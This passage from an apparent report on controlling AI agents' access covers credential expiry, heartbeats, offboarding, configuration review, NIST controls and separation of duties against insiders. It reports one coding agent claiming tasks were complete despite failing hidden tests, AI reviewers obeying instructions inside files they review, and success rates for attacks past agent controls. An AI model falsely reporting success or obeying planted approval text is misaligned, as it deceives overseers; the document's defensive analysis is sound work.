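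The time limit depends on several assumptions. The parent's signing key must stay secret, so Deochake keeps it in secure hardware. The target system must already have the matching public key, and its clock must be nearly right. If the clock is 15 seconds slow, the limit rises to 55 seconds, and if it is more than 30 seconds slow, the guarantee fails. The authority at the top of the hierarchy must also be trustworthy. The 40 seconds begin when somebody stops the parent, so any delay in noticing the problem adds to the total.

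Heartbeats added 0.71% to the time agents took to complete tasks. The larger drawback is that a network fault can stop legitimate work, since an agent that receives no heartbeats for 40 seconds loses its access. In a simulation that lost 10% of messages, target systems wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but a sub-agent that holds future heartbeats can keep working longer after its parent stops.

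An organisation can apply the same idea to people by asking each agent's owner to confirm every month that the agent is still needed. If the owner did not reply, the agent would lose its access. This is slower than a heartbeat, but it stops forgotten agents.

### The migration agent's exposure window, recalculated

The migration agent finished its work on day 14 but kept its administrator rights until a review on day 90, an exposure window of 76 days. The table shows what would have happened with other controls, assuming that software renews the one-hour tokens automatically and that the target systems don't contact the issuer.

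| Control | Window if someone stops the agent's access on day 14 | Window if nobody acts until day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date, day 14 | None | None |
| One-hour token | Up to 1 hour | 76 days and up to 1 hour |
| Heartbeat | Up to 40 seconds | 76 days and up to 40 seconds |
| Fixed end date with one-hour tokens | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |

Only the fixed end date ends access even if everyone forgets to revoke it. In the last row, access can continue for up to an hour after the end date because the issuer might provide a token just before then. The issuer can prevent this by never setting a token to expire after the grant ends.

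A fixed end date is less useful when work finishes early. If the migration had ended on day 9, the agent would have kept its rights for five unnecessary days. With a heartbeat, the team could have ended the access within 40 seconds by stopping the parent process. The fixed date is still useful alongside a heartbeat because it ends the access if the team forgets to stop the process.

In the version of the example where the agent checked its permissions only at start-up, a fresh check at every action would have cut the window from 90 days to 76. The 76 days would have remained because the agent's permission was officially valid until the reviewer removed it.

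### Offboarding an agent

Agents need an offboarding process, as employees do. It starts when the organisation registers the agent, because nobody can fully retire an agent without knowing what it has. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording its owner, tools, memory stores, approval rules and whether it may create sub-agents, among other things. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on the register. An unregistered agent would then stop working even if nobody had found it.

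Surapani and colleagues give each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspension is useful when an owner leaves and nobody is sure whether the agent is still needed, because the organisation can stop its access at once and decide later whether to retire it. Retiring an agent does not delete it, because investigators may need its records.

When an agent's owner resigns or changes jobs, human resources should notify whoever keeps the register. A new owner can then take over the agent after confirming what it is for and what access it needs. If nobody does so by the old owner's last day, the organisation should suspend the agent. Automatically naming the owner's manager would fill the gap in the register but wouldn't show that anyone needs the agent. If the owner is being dismissed, the organisation should suspend the agent before telling them, since one of the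 Akhter brothers allegedly deleted 96 databases in only about an hour.

Retiring an agent involves more than disabling its account:

1. Stop its schedule and triggers, and cancel any jobs already in the queue.
2. Revoke its credentials, and replace any shared keys that it or its maker could read.
3. Remove it from groups and roles that give it inherited privileges.
4. Revoke access that it passed to sub-agents, and retire those that nobody else needs.
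5. Delete its remembered approvals, and archive the records that investigators might need.
6. Test whether any of its access still works.

Ending a sub-agent's access is awkward because more than one agent may have granted it. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking each delegation separately. A sub-agent remains active while it has at least one valid source of authority and must stop once it has lost them all, even if it runs at another company.

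Judging revocations separately can leave an agent running after its authority has ended. Suppose a reporting sub-agent has permission from both the migration agent and an audit agent. If the company retires only one of them, the sub-agent can continue. If it retires both, the sub-agent has no authority left, but an administrator who considered each retirement separately and combined the answers would leave it running. *VERA* therefore requires systems to work out simultaneous revocations together.

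The final test is easy to skip because the administrator's screen already shows the agent as disabled. But *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) says that after an organisation withdraws some authority, it must show that nothing created under that authority can still make a protected change, including tokens passed to other agents and operations already under way.

An authorised tester could try the old credentials on each target system and confirm that it refuses them. The organisation could then monitor those systems' logs for any sign of the agent. It should do so for longer than both the longest token lifetime and the longest interval between scheduled runs, because a monthly job may not appear in the logs for several weeks.

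### Identity products and NIST

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides several of the necessary parts, including identities that an administrator can disable and a requirement that each new agent have a sponsor, a person accountable for it. However, the agent may not still have a suitable sponsor a year later. An organisation choosing an identity product should find out what happens when a sponsor leaves, and whether access ends if nobody responds to a reminder. It should also ask whether disabling an agent cancels its existing tokens or only stops it from getting new ones. If existing tokens still work, the agent can keep its access until the last one expires.

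An identity product cannot fully retire an agent if it does not control all of the agent's access. After an administrator disables an agent in the company's directory, a supplier's system may still accept a key that the maker pasted into the agent's configuration. The agent's entry in the register needs to include such keys.

NIST's concept paper on agent identity is still a draft. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites another NIST effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Until standards are finished, the six agencies' guidance is the more practical official source on expiry. Under that guidance, agents should not delegate access without approval unless the delegation has an explicit expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom.

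### Long jobs and tired approvers

Many administrators reasonably dislike expiry because it can stop useful work. A migration that loses its access halfway through may leave some customers in the old database and some in the new one. In the Portico results, 11 of 42 runs did not finish when grants could close during the task.

Asking a person to approve every renewal would not solve this. An agent working continuously for 14 days needs 336 one-hour tokens, and nobody would examine 336 requests properly. Sharma and colleagues warn that users who must confirm a stream of detailed calls will turn on automatic approval. Many tasks would produce such a stream, since 44 of their 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

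The organisation can avoid most of these requests by separating renewal from extension. Software can renew a token as often as needed until the approved end date, and only a later date or wider access needs a person's approval. The migration agent would then need one approval at the start and another if the work overran. Progent's results suggest this kind of division can work, because only 6% of its policy updates would have widened the agent's access and so needed approval.

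Long jobs also need a safe way to stop. A week before the end date, the system could prompt the agent's owner to check whether the work is on schedule. If the work is late, the owner could request three more days for the remaining records instead of another 14 days for the whole database. The agent could also save its progress after each batch, so that losing access delays the migration without damaging the data. For a few jobs, such as keeping a hospital system running, an abrupt stop may be more dangerous than leaving the agent with some access. Those jobs need a slower shutdown and a named person to take over when the agent stops.

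### The person who can extend the access

An expiry date ends access on time if someone forgets to revoke it or if the insider has lost control of the agent's settings, but not if the insider can change the date. If the maker of the migration agent could move the date from day 14 to day 104, the agent would keep its rights until the review on day 90, and the exposure window would again be 76 days. The records would look better than in the original case, because they would show a grant still within its approved period.

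None of the four defensive papers tests its defense against a malicious administrator. Each assumes that some part of the system, human or technical, is trustworthy, and an insider might control that part.

| Paper | Threat it tests | What an insider could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | Misleading files or tool results that steer a coding agent | Write a contract whose grants never close |
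| Sharma and colleagues | A compromised agent that departs from the user's task | Write a harmful task and sign it |
| Shi and colleagues | Instructions hidden in material that the agent reads | Approve a wider policy |
| Deochake | Sub-agents that continue after shutdown, stolen sub-agent keys and network failures | Keep the parent process running |

Despite these gaps, the methods can still help against some insiders. An employee who can send requests to an agent but can't edit its settings faces the same barriers as an outsider who plants instructions in an email. With Progent, for instance, a fixed company-wide rule could forbid the agent to delete logs, whoever asks. The gaps matter most for makers and administrators, who are also best placed to preserve access.

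Expiry times are little protection against an insider who controls the system that issues credentials, because anyone who can sign a credential can also choose its expiry time. The former Coupang developer, for example, forged customers' login passes with a stolen signing key.

The power to extend access must therefore lie with someone who doesn't build or run the agent. The maker can request more time, but should not be able to approve the request, edit the expiry rule, or issue a credential outside the normal process. The agent must not have those powers either, because the maker could instruct it to use them. A system the maker doesn't control should record every extension and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can spot a two-week grant that somebody has kept renewing for six months.

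## How should changes to an agent's configuration be reviewed?

An end date limits an agent's access only while the date stays in the configuration. In a configuration review, someone other than the person making a change examines it before it takes effect, as many software teams already do with code. An agent's settings need the same review even when they don't look like code, because one sentence or blank field can change what the agent does for months.

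### One change from request to retirement

Suppose that on day 8 of the migration, the team finds that some customer records refer to invoices in a separate billing database. The agent needs to read those invoices until the migration ends on day 14. A careful organisation would handle the change like this:

1. The maker writes a request that states the purpose, the access and the end date: read invoices, to match them to customers, until day 14.
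2. Software compares the agent's permissions before and after the change.
3. The team tests the new version on copies of the databases.
4. Someone other than the maker approves that exact version.
5. The release system signs it, and the agent platform refuses to run any version without a valid signature.
6. After release, software reads the live settings and compares them with the approved ones.
7. If something goes wrong, an administrator restores the previous version.
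8. On day 14 the access ends, and the team deletes the instructions that went with it.

A precise purpose lets the reviewer check the permissions against it. If the person making the change wrote only "improve billing support", the reviewer could not tell whether permission to edit invoices was excessive.

The tests should include actions that ought to fail. The team could have the agent try to alter an invoice, then set the test system's clock to day 15 and have the agent try to read one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes testing in a separate environment to look for "intentional malice" as well as flaws.

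The approver's signature ties the approval to one version of the configuration, so if the maker edits the settings afterwards, the signature no longer matches them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend cryptographic integrity checks on an agent's task definitions and constraints. A valid signature doesn't show that the approver understood the change.

Step 6 is worth the trouble because even careful people can release something other than what they planned. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents under a plan published in advance. The plan specified a model for one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, but the command that started it left out that setting, so the tool used its default model.

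If an administrator rolls the agent's configuration back to the day 10 version on day 20, the agent could regain access that ended on day 14, unless the system that grants access enforces the end date separately. Rollback also doesn't retrieve data the agent has already sent or erase what it has remembered.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a review of research on the files that instruct coding agents, reports that these files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. Outdated text can still affect an agent's work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents following an obsolete description of a program even when the program contradicts it.

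### What to review besides code

Each part of a configuration can change an agent's access or hide its use.

| Part | A small edit that matters | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new recipient for a weekly report | Whether that person may see the data |
| Tool list | A tool that sends files outside the company | What the agent can do by combining its tools |
| Credentials | A reference to a different key | What the key opens and when it expires |
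| Schedule | A run that continues after the project | Who still needs the result |
| Memory | A stored preference to skip confirmation | Who added it, and whether the software treats it as permission |
| Approval rules | A payment limit raised from $500 to $5,000 | What can now happen without a person |
| Logging | A shorter period for keeping records | What an investigator would lose |

Reviewers need to consider the whole tool list when someone adds a tool. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in a reply that a user can see, even though each tool enforces its own restrictions.

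A reviewer who reads only an agent's instruction file will usually have to look in another system to find out what the agent can do. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories. Fewer than 1% declared what the agent was allowed to do, compared with 33% of the files that run automated jobs such as software tests. The exact share is uncertain because the search for declarations was unreliable and found only 31 genuine ones in the agent files. Some projects may also set permissions elsewhere.

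An agent's memory is hard to review this way because it changes during ordinary use, and nobody could approve every entry. An organisation can instead have the software that checks tool calls ignore any permission that exists only in memory. Reviewers can then concentrate on entries that mention approvals, recipients or exceptions.

### An edit that removes an end date

On day 12, the maker of the migration agent submits another change, described as "Use the standard access profile". An access profile is a named set of permissions that several agents share.

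| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move customer records | Move customer records |
| Access | Administrator of customer databases; read billing | "Database maintenance" profile |
| Access ends | Day 14 | Line deleted |
| Approval before deleting records | Required | Required |

An ordinary text comparison shows one changed line, one deleted line and a sensible description. In this example the profile has no end date of its own, and the platform treats a missing date as permission to continue indefinitely, but the reviewer might reasonably assume that the profile has one.

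The reviewer should see the agent's effective access, which is what it can do after the software has looked up every profile, group and default.

| Effective access | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer databases | Administrator until day 14 | Administrator, no end date | Longer |
| Billing database | Read until day 14 | Read and edit, no end date | Wider and longer |
| Deleting records | Needs approval | Needs approval | None |

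The reviewer can ask what work will remain after day 14. The person who made the edit may have wanted only to tidy the settings, but the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether that is true. The reviewer can ask for a version that keeps the end date and the read-only limit. If the reviewer approves the edit without noticing its effect, the agent may keep its administrator rights until the quarterly review on day 90.

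A better platform would reject a configuration with no end date. It could also compare the old and new permissions logically, as Progent's solver does, and flag any increase in permissions, regardless of what the maker wrote in the description.

### Checking what is running

Reviewers can examine only the changes that somebody submits, so the organisation also has to check which agents are running. It can use the offboarding register for this check if the register also lists each agent's approved version and end date. Software can compare the register with agents found through other systems, such as the directory that issues identities and the service that issues keys. The comparison has to match individual agents, because the totals can be equal even when the lists differ. For example, the register and a scan could each show 120 agents even though five running agents are unregistered and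 five registered agents no longer run.

A version history records who changed each setting, when, and which request authorised it. Administrators can also use it to restore a known version. Makers should be able to add new versions but not rewrite old ones.

Software can detect altered settings by calculating a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and comparing it with the hash of the approved version. Any edit should produce a different hash. Madatha built a system that does this and tested it on ten altered files. It refused to install any of them. This confirms that the check works as designed, but is little evidence of how well it would stop an insider. In the default setup, a program running under the same user account could forge the record of approved hashes. An organisation worried about makers should therefore keep that record where makers can't edit it.

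Configuration drift is a difference between the approved configuration and the one in use. Madatha also measures drift by how much wording two versions share, which can help reviewers find large rewrites. This measure would be poor at detecting the deleted end date, because the two versions would be nearly identical. Any unapproved difference in permissions, end dates, approval rules or logging should raise an alert.

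Daily comparisons can miss a setting that someone changes and restores between checks, so the platform should also record each change as it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly auditing identities and privileges for drift, and comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That proof would not cover instructions or permissions stored outside that code unless the organisation included them.

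### CM-3, CM-5 and the unfinished NIST overlays

Two controls in SP 800-53 cover most of this process. CM-3, "Configuration Change Control", requires an organisation to decide which changes need review, consider their effects on security and privacy, record its decisions, and monitor what happens afterwards. CM-5, "Access Restrictions for Change", limits who can make changes. An organisation needs both, because without CM-5 a person with editing rights can ignore the process. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's instructions.

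CM-5 also has an optional enhancement, dual authorization, that requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. NIST suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk that the two collude.

NIST groups controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, but an organisation can follow its baseline and still lack some useful protections. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, only the high baseline includes the enhancement that blocks changes until the right people have approved them. No baseline includes the separate enhancement that checks for unauthorised changes. Both are worth requiring for any agent that can make payments or administer a database, whichever baseline the organisation uses.

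NIST is developing overlays that adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, but it has not yet published one for agents. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed uses. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

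The most recent document on that page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures. It lists CM-3 and CM-5 among the controls that NIST may include, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The agent overlay is last in the planned series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, organisations can apply the existing controls by treating an agent's instructions, memory and tool lists as configuration settings.

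### Why periodic access reviews fail

In a periodic access review, someone decides which existing permissions to keep. The review can catch permissions that had no end date and those left over from work that finished early. NIST's CM-5 control includes regular reassessment of the right to change live systems, and each organisation decides how often to do it.

Reviewers often have a reason to renew every permission. If they remove one that an agent needs, a colleague may complain the next morning, but nobody may ever notice if they keep an unnecessary one. Time pressure also encourages this, since a manager with two hours to review 400 permissions can spend only 18 seconds on each.

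Reviews work better if access ends unless a reviewer renews it. If reviewers don't respond to 30 of 100 requests, a system that renews by default keeps 30 permissions that nobody has examined, while one that ends access removes all 30, including some that people still need. The organisation can reduce the disruption by warning owners in advance and giving essential services more notice. It should also ask reviewers to name the current task that needs each permission, because they can tick "still required" without knowing anything about the agent.

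A conscientious reviewer may still not know which permissions an agent needs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a way to find out by experiment:

1. A language model reads an agent's instruction file and lists the permissions it asks for.
2. The system runs the agent on a task with all of those permissions.
3. It repeats the task from the same starting point with one permission removed.
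4. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the agent's instruction file tells it to upload an archive to another computer before finishing. Aletheia flags the upload because the agent can rename the function correctly with the connection blocked.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. The average check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. But the malicious files came from one collection of known attacks, which may be easier to recognise than an insider's plausible request for a little more access. Each result also covers only the task tested, so a permission that an agent needs once a year can look unnecessary, as it can in a scan. Someone other than the maker has to write the tests, because the maker could write one that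 requires the unnecessary permission.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends reviewing instructions at regular intervals, and also after an agent's error or a relevant change to the software. The study could not establish the best interval. For permissions, an organisation might also hold a review when the owner changes or a project ends.

### Does review catch bad changes?

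The best evidence shows that reviews of agent instructions are often missing or superficial. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files in 2,246 popular public repositories. It checked the comments on each change for concerns about the instructions raised by anyone other than the change's author.

| What happened | Changes | Share |
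|---|---|---|
| No effective review by anyone else | 721 | 25% |
| Reviewers discussed only other parts of the change | 949 | 33% |
| Reviewers addressed the instructions but raised no concern | 408 | 14% |
| Reviewers raised a concern about the instructions | 792 | 28% |

Some changes need no objection, so reviewers may have read some of the 408 carefully and rightly approved them. The 949 are more worrying because an ordinary count would include them as reviewed. About 69% of all the changes were submitted with other files, typically four, and reviewers may have concentrated on the code. Requiring a separate request for any change to an agent's permissions or instructions would make such changes harder to overlook.

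The study probably understates how often people skip review in the repositories it covers, because it included only changes with at least one comment from someone other than the author. Private companies may skip review less often if they require approval, or more often if they have no outside contributors watching. The study also measured reviewers' comments on ordinary changes, so it can't show how often reviewers would catch an insider trying to make a harmful edit look routine.

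Human reviewers can spot dangerous permissions. In one of the study's examples, a reviewer warned that a proposed setting allowed every use of a file-reading command, so the agent might read a file of secrets and send it to the model. But only 1.6% of human comments concerned security. Reviewers also often have little security content to check, since *Agent READMEs* (2025) found security instructions in only about 15% of the instruction files it classified.

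AI reviewers are so far a poor substitute for human ones. Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents 446 of the changes and the surrounding code, then checked whether the agents raised the same concerns as human reviewers. The best agent found 3.9% of the humans' 1,912 concerns, the worst found 1.3%, and the three together found 6.9%. Of the 38 security concerns, two agents found one each and the third found none. By comparison, individual tools found 20–32% of the concerns in one code review benchmark.

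The strict scoring gave the agents no credit for valid problems that humans had missed. The researchers used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting problem is that an AI reviewer may treat the file under review as its own instructions, which Yang and colleagues saw in several cases. A maker could exploit this by adding an instruction to approve the change. The organisation should give an AI reviewer its instructions separately and present the file only as material to examine.

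Frequent edits to an agent configuration file do not necessarily mean that anyone is reviewing it carefully, and studies differ on how often people edit these files. Madatha found that 58% of files had only one recorded version, while *Agent READMEs* reports that people had modified 59–67% of files more than once. The two studies used different samples, and Madatha's figure is high partly because many of the files were only a few months old.

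### The uncertain effects of plain language

A reviewer can calculate the effect of removing an end date, but can't reliably predict the effect of adding a sentence to an agent's instructions. Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules. On the test tasks, the rule to add a safeguard against repeated requests conflicted with the rule to do exactly what the task specified.

Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the safeguard rule, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported that the task was complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri worked alone and ran each combination once, and the 11 steps came from only four small projects. Still, someone who read the file and tested it with only one of the other agents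 would have had little warning that Codex CLI's score would fall so far.

Organisations should test instructions on the model that will use them, and repeat the tests when the model changes. One successful run isn't enough. If an instruction causes a harmful action in 5% of runs, ten runs have about a 60% chance of missing it, and testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

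Dhuri also placed a filter between the agents and a test service to block forbidden requests. Agents tried to make such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped every one. Because of an error in the test script, Dhuri could not tell whether the rules alone would have kept agents away from the service. If a reviewer would worry about an agent ignoring an instruction, the organisation should also enforce the limit through permissions.

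### Changes outside the normal route

Some changes never reach the reviewer of the agent's settings. An administrator might add the agent to a group with more privileges, a colleague might edit a profile that several agents share, or a supplier might alter a tool. The organisation can prevent some of these changes by letting only the release system write to live settings. For group memberships and shared profiles, software can list every affected agent and notify the owners before the change takes effect. A supplier may give no notice, so the organisation's only options are to approve specific versions of the tool where possible and monitor the agent for differences.

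Emergency changes need a faster route. If the procurement agent starts paying invoices twice overnight, the engineer on call should be able to disable the payment tool at once, because that change only reduces what the agent can do. The same rule should not allow the engineer to turn off logging or approval, even if the change removes a setting.

Giving an agent more access in an emergency is riskier. A second person on call could approve the extra access for four hours, after which the access system would remove it automatically. A reviewer should check the change against the incident record the next working day. CM-3 includes unscheduled changes in change control, so the full review should still happen even if urgency delays it.

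The organisation should also count how often each team uses the emergency route. If 40 of a team's 100 changes in a quarter went through it, either the normal process is too slow or people have learned to avoid it.

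## Who should request, approve, run and audit an agent?

A configuration review gives little protection if the person who makes a change can approve it alone or later delete the record of it. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can both complete and conceal it. Businesses used this to control money for centuries before anyone applied it to computers.

### From two keys to AC-5

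Saltzer and Schroeder describe the principle of "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credit R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock requiring two keys is stronger than one requiring a single key. If different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do systems that fire a nuclear weapon only when two people give the command.

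It is hard to tell who holds a key. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could reach a file, an administrator has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Microsoft's agent identities raise the same problem, because a technical owner can replace the sponsor who is supposed to be accountable for the agent.

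In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied separation of duties to commercial computing. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. Their model lets people change important data only through approved programs, and its basic rule bars anyone who can create or certify such a program from running it. Under that rule, the maker of the procurement agent could not use it to pay invoices. The paper led to a workshop that October, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

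The modern official version is control AC-5 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and to set people's access to match. NIST includes it in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but not for low-impact ones. Its one specific rule is that the people who administer access should not also administer audit.

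NIST adds that a separation-of-duties violation can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider them together. For example, the maker of the migration agent might have no approval rights of their own on the agent platform but belong to a directory group that has them.

### Fixed roles and rules for each transaction

An organisation can separate duties by role. In a team of six engineers, three might build agents and three might approve changes, with nobody in both groups. An auditor can check this easily by comparing the two lists. But it wastes people's skills, and it can fail when someone changes role. An engineer who submits a request on Monday and moves to the approvers on Wednesday could approve that request on Thursday without ever being in both groups at once.

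The alternative is to apply the rule to each transaction, so that all six engineers can request and approve, but nobody can approve their own request. Nash and Poland described a rule of this type that businesses used but that could not be enforced through the US government's computer security criteria alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly although it did not follow Clark and Wilson's rules.

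*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, bars people from publishing any version they wrote, even if they are reviewers. The rule applies to each transaction, and the service that stores the documents enforces it, so people can't get round it by using different software to send the request.

A transaction rule against approving one's own requests has to identify the person behind each request. If a maker has an agent submit a change and then approves it, the record shows different names for the author and approver, but one person did both. Someone with two accounts can do the same. Transaction rules also don't stop two engineers from always approving each other's requests. Fixed roles are therefore safer for logs and audit, which need independence from the team, while transaction rules suit everyday approvals.

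### Five powers over one agent

Five powers affect whether someone can extend the migration agent's administrator rights from day 14 to day 104, and whether anyone notices.

| Power | What it covers here | What someone with only this power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting access | Asking for the later date | Nothing until someone else approves |
| Approving access | Accepting or refusing the later date | Nothing until someone else asks |
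| Changing the configuration | Entering the new date | Extend the access, but leave a record with no approval |
| Controlling the logs | Deciding what the system records and keeps | Conceal an extension, but not make one |
| Auditing | Comparing changes with approvals | Overlook an extension, but not make one |

A person who holds only one of the five powers cannot both extend the access and conceal the extension. Four of the ten possible pairs of powers would let one person do both.

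| Powers held by one person | What that person could do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request and approve | Approve their own request, which a colleague then enters in good faith | Bar |
| Approve and change the configuration | Enter the later date and approve it | Bar |
| Change the configuration and control the logs | Enter the later date and delete the record | Bar |
| Change the configuration and audit | Enter the later date and ignore it in the audit | Bar |
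| Approve, and either control the logs or audit | Hide their own bad approvals, but not start an extension | Bar where staffing allows, as AC-5 advises |
| Request, and either control the logs or audit | Hide misuse of access they already have | Avoid |
| Control the logs and audit | Cover up for someone else | Allow if another team keeps a copy of the logs |
| Request and change the configuration | Enter the later date once someone else has approved it | Allow |

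An auditor would catch the first two cases by comparing the names in the record, but would miss them by checking only that an approval exists, because both have one.

Three people can satisfy all the restrictions in the table. The maker requests access and changes the configuration, a second person approves, and a third controls and audits the logs. The platform also has to stop them from giving themselves one another's permissions, because otherwise the restrictions depend on each person choosing to follow them.

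The organisation must also count the powers that people can use through agents, such as an agent's permission to delete logs.

### Dividing the work between agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating duties among agents by giving them roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. They do not explain what each role does, but going by the names, the procurement agent could be split into three. A Reader would open suppliers' emails and extract the invoice details, an Orchestrator would decide what to do next, and an Actuator would make the payment. A hidden instruction in an invoice to pay a different account would then reach an agent that has no access to payments. The Actuator would still need to check the payment details against the supplier's record, since the Reader might pass on a false account number.

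*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, applies the same principle to software. One agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs the program but can't change it.

The six agencies' ban on agents modifying their own privileges blocks one way of bypassing the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for explicit authorisation whenever an agent's access increases.

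The ban also needs to cover indirect routes, because two agents that can't raise their own privileges might still raise each other's. L3M allows an agent to grant rights to the agents it creates but never to itself, which is sensible as long as a new agent can't receive more rights than its creator has. Otherwise, an agent could create a more powerful one and tell it what to do.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested dividing an agent's work among four parts. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the record. The gate and executor are ordinary software, and each approval covers one exact file and works only once.

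In the main test, 98.3% of 117 attempts to get a harmful action past the controls succeeded when the agent acted directly. A simple rule check cut this to 43.6%, the full four-part design to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer, to 7.7%. The 7.7% figure came from a model of the sandbox, but tests on the real one gave a similar overall result, with five of 66 attempts succeeding. Separating the parts helped, but nearly a third of attempts still succeeded until Jing also restricted what the executor could access.

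Jing also found that the audit record lost about 10% of entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. A file lock fixed this. Before the fix, even an honest and independent auditor could have missed an action because its entry was missing.

These results assume that the attacker can't alter the gate, its rules or the record, but a maker who configures all four parts can alter them. Similarly, someone who writes the instructions and chooses the permissions for the Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator can tell the Reader which supplier to report, the Orchestrator to accept it and the Actuator to pay. The log would show three agents agreeing, although only one person made the decision.

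Splitting the agents still limits the damage from an outsider's hidden instruction or from an employee who can only send requests. But it restrains the maker only if someone else controls at least one part that a harmful action must go through. In the procurement example, the finance team could control the Actuator's payment limits and list of approved suppliers, so the maker could propose a false payment but not complete it.

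Research on agents often leaves out insider misuse. For example, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explicitly excludes failures where a person breaks the agreed rules.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of bad changes. If a second reviewer is just as good and works independently, the chance that both miss a bad change is:

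0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%

Now suppose the second reviewer simply follows the first half the time and checks properly the other half:

(0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.195, or 19.5%

Out of 100 bad changes, the independent second reviewer catches 21 that the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer who copies the first one's decision half the time catches 10.5, though each change has the same number of signatures in both cases.

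Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose 20 of the 100 bad changes look so routine that both reviewers miss them, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the other 80. Each reviewer then misses 30 changes overall, and an average of 21.25, or about 21%, get past both: the 20 disguised changes and 1.25 of the rest. This may be closer to what happens with an insider, who has good reason to make a harmful change look routine.

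Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, which provides some field evidence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. If the second reviewer in the example simply copied the first in the other 99% of checks, the pair would miss 29.8% of bad changes, hardly better than one reviewer. This is a worst case, because nurses presumably still notice some things after a colleague has influenced them.

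*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, helps explain the copying. Nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks. Some also thought it pointless to recheck a familiar dose that had been right earlier in the week. Someone approving the tenth extension for the same agent might well think the same, even if the agent's work had finished after the ninth.

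Studies disagree about whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found about 30% less risk of a missed dose with double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent. An audit of hospital records, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds of harmful errors, but other differences between the cases may explain some of that association.

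These studies all concern honest mistakes by people who want the check to succeed. They support making reviews independent, but they don't measure how often a second approver would stop an employee trying to keep access. Jing's experiment doesn't measure this either, because it had no human approvers and no insider in control of the rules.

Organisations can make it harder for one reviewer to copy the other. The second reviewer could see the request and the agent's effective access, but see the first reviewer's decision and comments only after recording their own. The reviewers could also answer different questions. One might check whether the migration still needs the billing database, while the other checks whether the permissions go beyond reading invoices. An authorised tester could occasionally submit a harmless change that breaks the rules, to see whether either reviewer notices.

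### Collusion

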